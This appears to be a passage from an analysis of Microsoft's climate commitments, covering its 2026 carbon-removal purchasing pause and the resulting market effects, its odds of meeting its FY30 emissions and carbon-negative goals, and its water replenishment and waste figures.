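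Bloomberg's *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market* (2026) reported that Microsoft staff had told at least three developers that the company was shelving contracts under negotiation. At least one other developer was advised to check its existing contract in case Microsoft tried to get out of it.

Microsoft still buys some carbon removal. *Un accord symbolique pour Microsoft dans la course au climat* (Servan, 2026) reports that Microsoft agreed in June to buy nearly 37,000 tons from Alt Carbon, an Indian company. Microsoft emitted that much about every 16 hours in FY25. Bloomberg figures cited in *Microsoft investit davantage dans une IA polluante et réduit de 80 %* (Loupia, 2026) show that by August, Microsoft's carbon removal purchases were down 80% from the same period a year earlier. Between April and June, the company spent $41 billion on AI infrastructure.

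The 80% fall is from a record level. At a fifth of its 2025 total, Microsoft would still contract for about 9 million tons a year, more than it did in 2023. It also signed contracts for 11.7 million tons between July 2025 and January 2026, before the reported pause.

Trellis' *The math behind Microsoft's plan to pause carbon removal purchases* suggests, more charitably, that Microsoft may have paused because it already had enough credits. At 6 million tons a year, about 70 million credits would last more than a decade. But Trellis notes that nobody outside the company knows how many of them will be delivered in that time. The calculation also works only if emissions fall by more than half, and three months after the article, Microsoft reported that they had risen 25%.

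Microsoft has contracted roughly enough carbon removal to meet its 2030 goal if it halves its emissions, but it slowed its purchases even as halving them became less likely.

### What the slowdown did to the market

BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated that Microsoft made 96% of carbon removal purchases in 2025, according to a story carried by the Miami Herald. CDR.fyi put Microsoft's share at about 90%, according to ESG Today's *Microsoft Pauses Carbon Removal Purchases*. S&P Global reported that, by CDR.fyi's count, Microsoft had bought more than 36.4 million tons by April 2026, while Frontier, the next largest buyer, had bought about 1.8 million. CDR.fyi's count is much lower than Microsoft's own because it focuses on durable removal methods and leaves out most forest projects.

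The carbon removal industry responded calmly in public to Microsoft's pause. Giana Amador, who leads the Carbon Removal Alliance, said in Axios' *Carbon removal leader say Microsoft pause isn't a death blow* (2026) that Microsoft's existing orders would keep shaping the market for several years. The head of sustainability at one Malaysian company told S&P Global that buyers weren't trying to resell their contracts on a large scale. Industry groups have an interest in sounding confident because their members need to raise money.

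Purchases of durable carbon removal by buyers other than Microsoft and Frontier grew by an average of 151% a year between 2021 and 2025, and the two quarters up to March 2026 were the strongest yet for these buyers. In June, a group of companies including Google, Anthropic and Salesforce pledged nearly $1 billion for future credits (Hale, 2026, *Google, Anthropic, Salesforce and others pledge nearly $1 billion*). That is a large sum for this market, but about an eighth of the estimated value of Microsoft's commitments.

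Carbon removal developers may not be able to wait for new buyers. More than 70% of the suppliers seeking finance in CDR.fyi's survey wanted it within three to six months, and Rink doubts that government policy will replace Microsoft's demand over the next few years. A developer who expected to sell half of a plant's output to Microsoft may be unable to borrow the money to build it. If enough projects fail this way, less carbon removal will be for sale when Microsoft returns to the market.

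### Two ways to succeed

Microsoft could buy enough carbon removal to be carbon negative in FY30 and still break its promise to cut Scope 3 emissions by more than half. Its wording has moved toward carbon negativity alone, which is the looser test. In the 2025 report, Microsoft defined its carbon goal as cutting emissions by more than half compared with 2020 and removing more than it emits. The progress page of the 2026 report describes "reducing emissions wherever possible and removing what remains". The Scope 3 promise is still in the fact sheet, which fewer readers are likely to see.

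The Science Based Targets initiative, which assesses corporate climate targets, doesn't let companies count carbon credits toward their near-term emissions cuts. Under its rules, Microsoft could not make up for missing its reduction target by buying carbon removal.

Microsoft had met only one of its older targets, which the initiative had approved, when changemakr.asia reported on them. It was sourcing 100% renewable electricity, but it had not met its targets to reduce Scope 3 emissions relative to revenue from a 2017 baseline and to avoid any absolute growth in Scope 3. In March 2024 the initiative removed Microsoft's separate commitment to set a net-zero target, along with those of more than 200 other companies that had not submitted targets in time.

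Outside assessments grew more doubtful during 2026. In April, Trellis judged that Microsoft's removal calculation roughly worked if the company could limit emissions from its data centers. In August, after the new emissions figures came out, Trellis judged that Microsoft would probably need more than 6 million credits in 2030 and noted that the company had not updated its estimate. Any emissions from the planned gas plants that are counted in Microsoft's headline total would raise the number of credits needed.

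Nakagawa maintains that the target is feasible and attributes the company's confidence to its long experience of creating new markets. Microsoft did largely create the market for durable carbon removal. But its wind and solar contracts took years to produce a large supply of power, and it now has less than four years to meet the target. In its 2026 report, Microsoft warns that it might fail to meet some goals "on time or at all" if partners or technologies fall short. Companies routinely include such warnings, so this one is weak evidence that Microsoft will miss its goals.

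Microsoft has internal figures that could help show whether it can still meet its 2030 goals. Every year, each of its business groups forecasts its emissions to 2030, and it revises the forecast as it adopts new ways to cut them. The company publishes the target these forecasts feed into, but is not known to have published the forecasts.

On the public evidence, Microsoft is very unlikely to halve its Scope 3 emissions by FY30. It would have to cut them almost three times as fast as they have been growing, while still building data centers. Becoming carbon negative by buying carbon removal is physically possible, but Microsoft is not on course to do it. The company would have to stop its emissions from growing and secure more than three times as much removal for FY30 as its contracts are likely to provide.

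### Water and waste

Microsoft has made more progress on water. In FY25 it replenished 14.3 million cubic meters through projects such as restoring watersheds, more than twice as much as the year before. It withdrew 13.3 million, so replenishment exceeded withdrawals for the first time. Microsoft also made its test stricter by comparing replenishment with all the water it withdraws instead of only the water it consumes, most of which evaporates in cooling.

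The surplus is small, though. Water withdrawals have nearly doubled since FY20 and grew by 14% in FY25. Another year of growth at that rate would erase the surplus unless replenishment grew too.

Microsoft's global water figures don't show local shortages. Half the water it withdrew in FY25 came from areas under water stress, where people and ecosystems already struggle to get enough. Water restored in one river basin doesn't help a town in another. Microsoft acknowledges this and says it now aims to replenish more than it withdraws in each priority region, but its global figures don't show how many regions meet that goal.

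The zero waste goal looks further off. Microsoft reused or recycled 92% of its retired servers and components in FY25, beating its 90% target for the second year running. But its operations generated 58,868 tons of waste, up from 41,290 the year before and 40,571 in FY20. Part of the increase came because Microsoft counted packaging for cloud hardware for the first time, so the figures aren't fully comparable.

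The operational waste Microsoft sent to landfills and incinerators rose from 13,005 tons to 22,719. The company diverted 61% of its operational waste from disposal, down from 69% in FY24 and 72% in FY20. These figures exclude construction waste, which Microsoft tracks separately. It diverted 90.5% of its construction waste.
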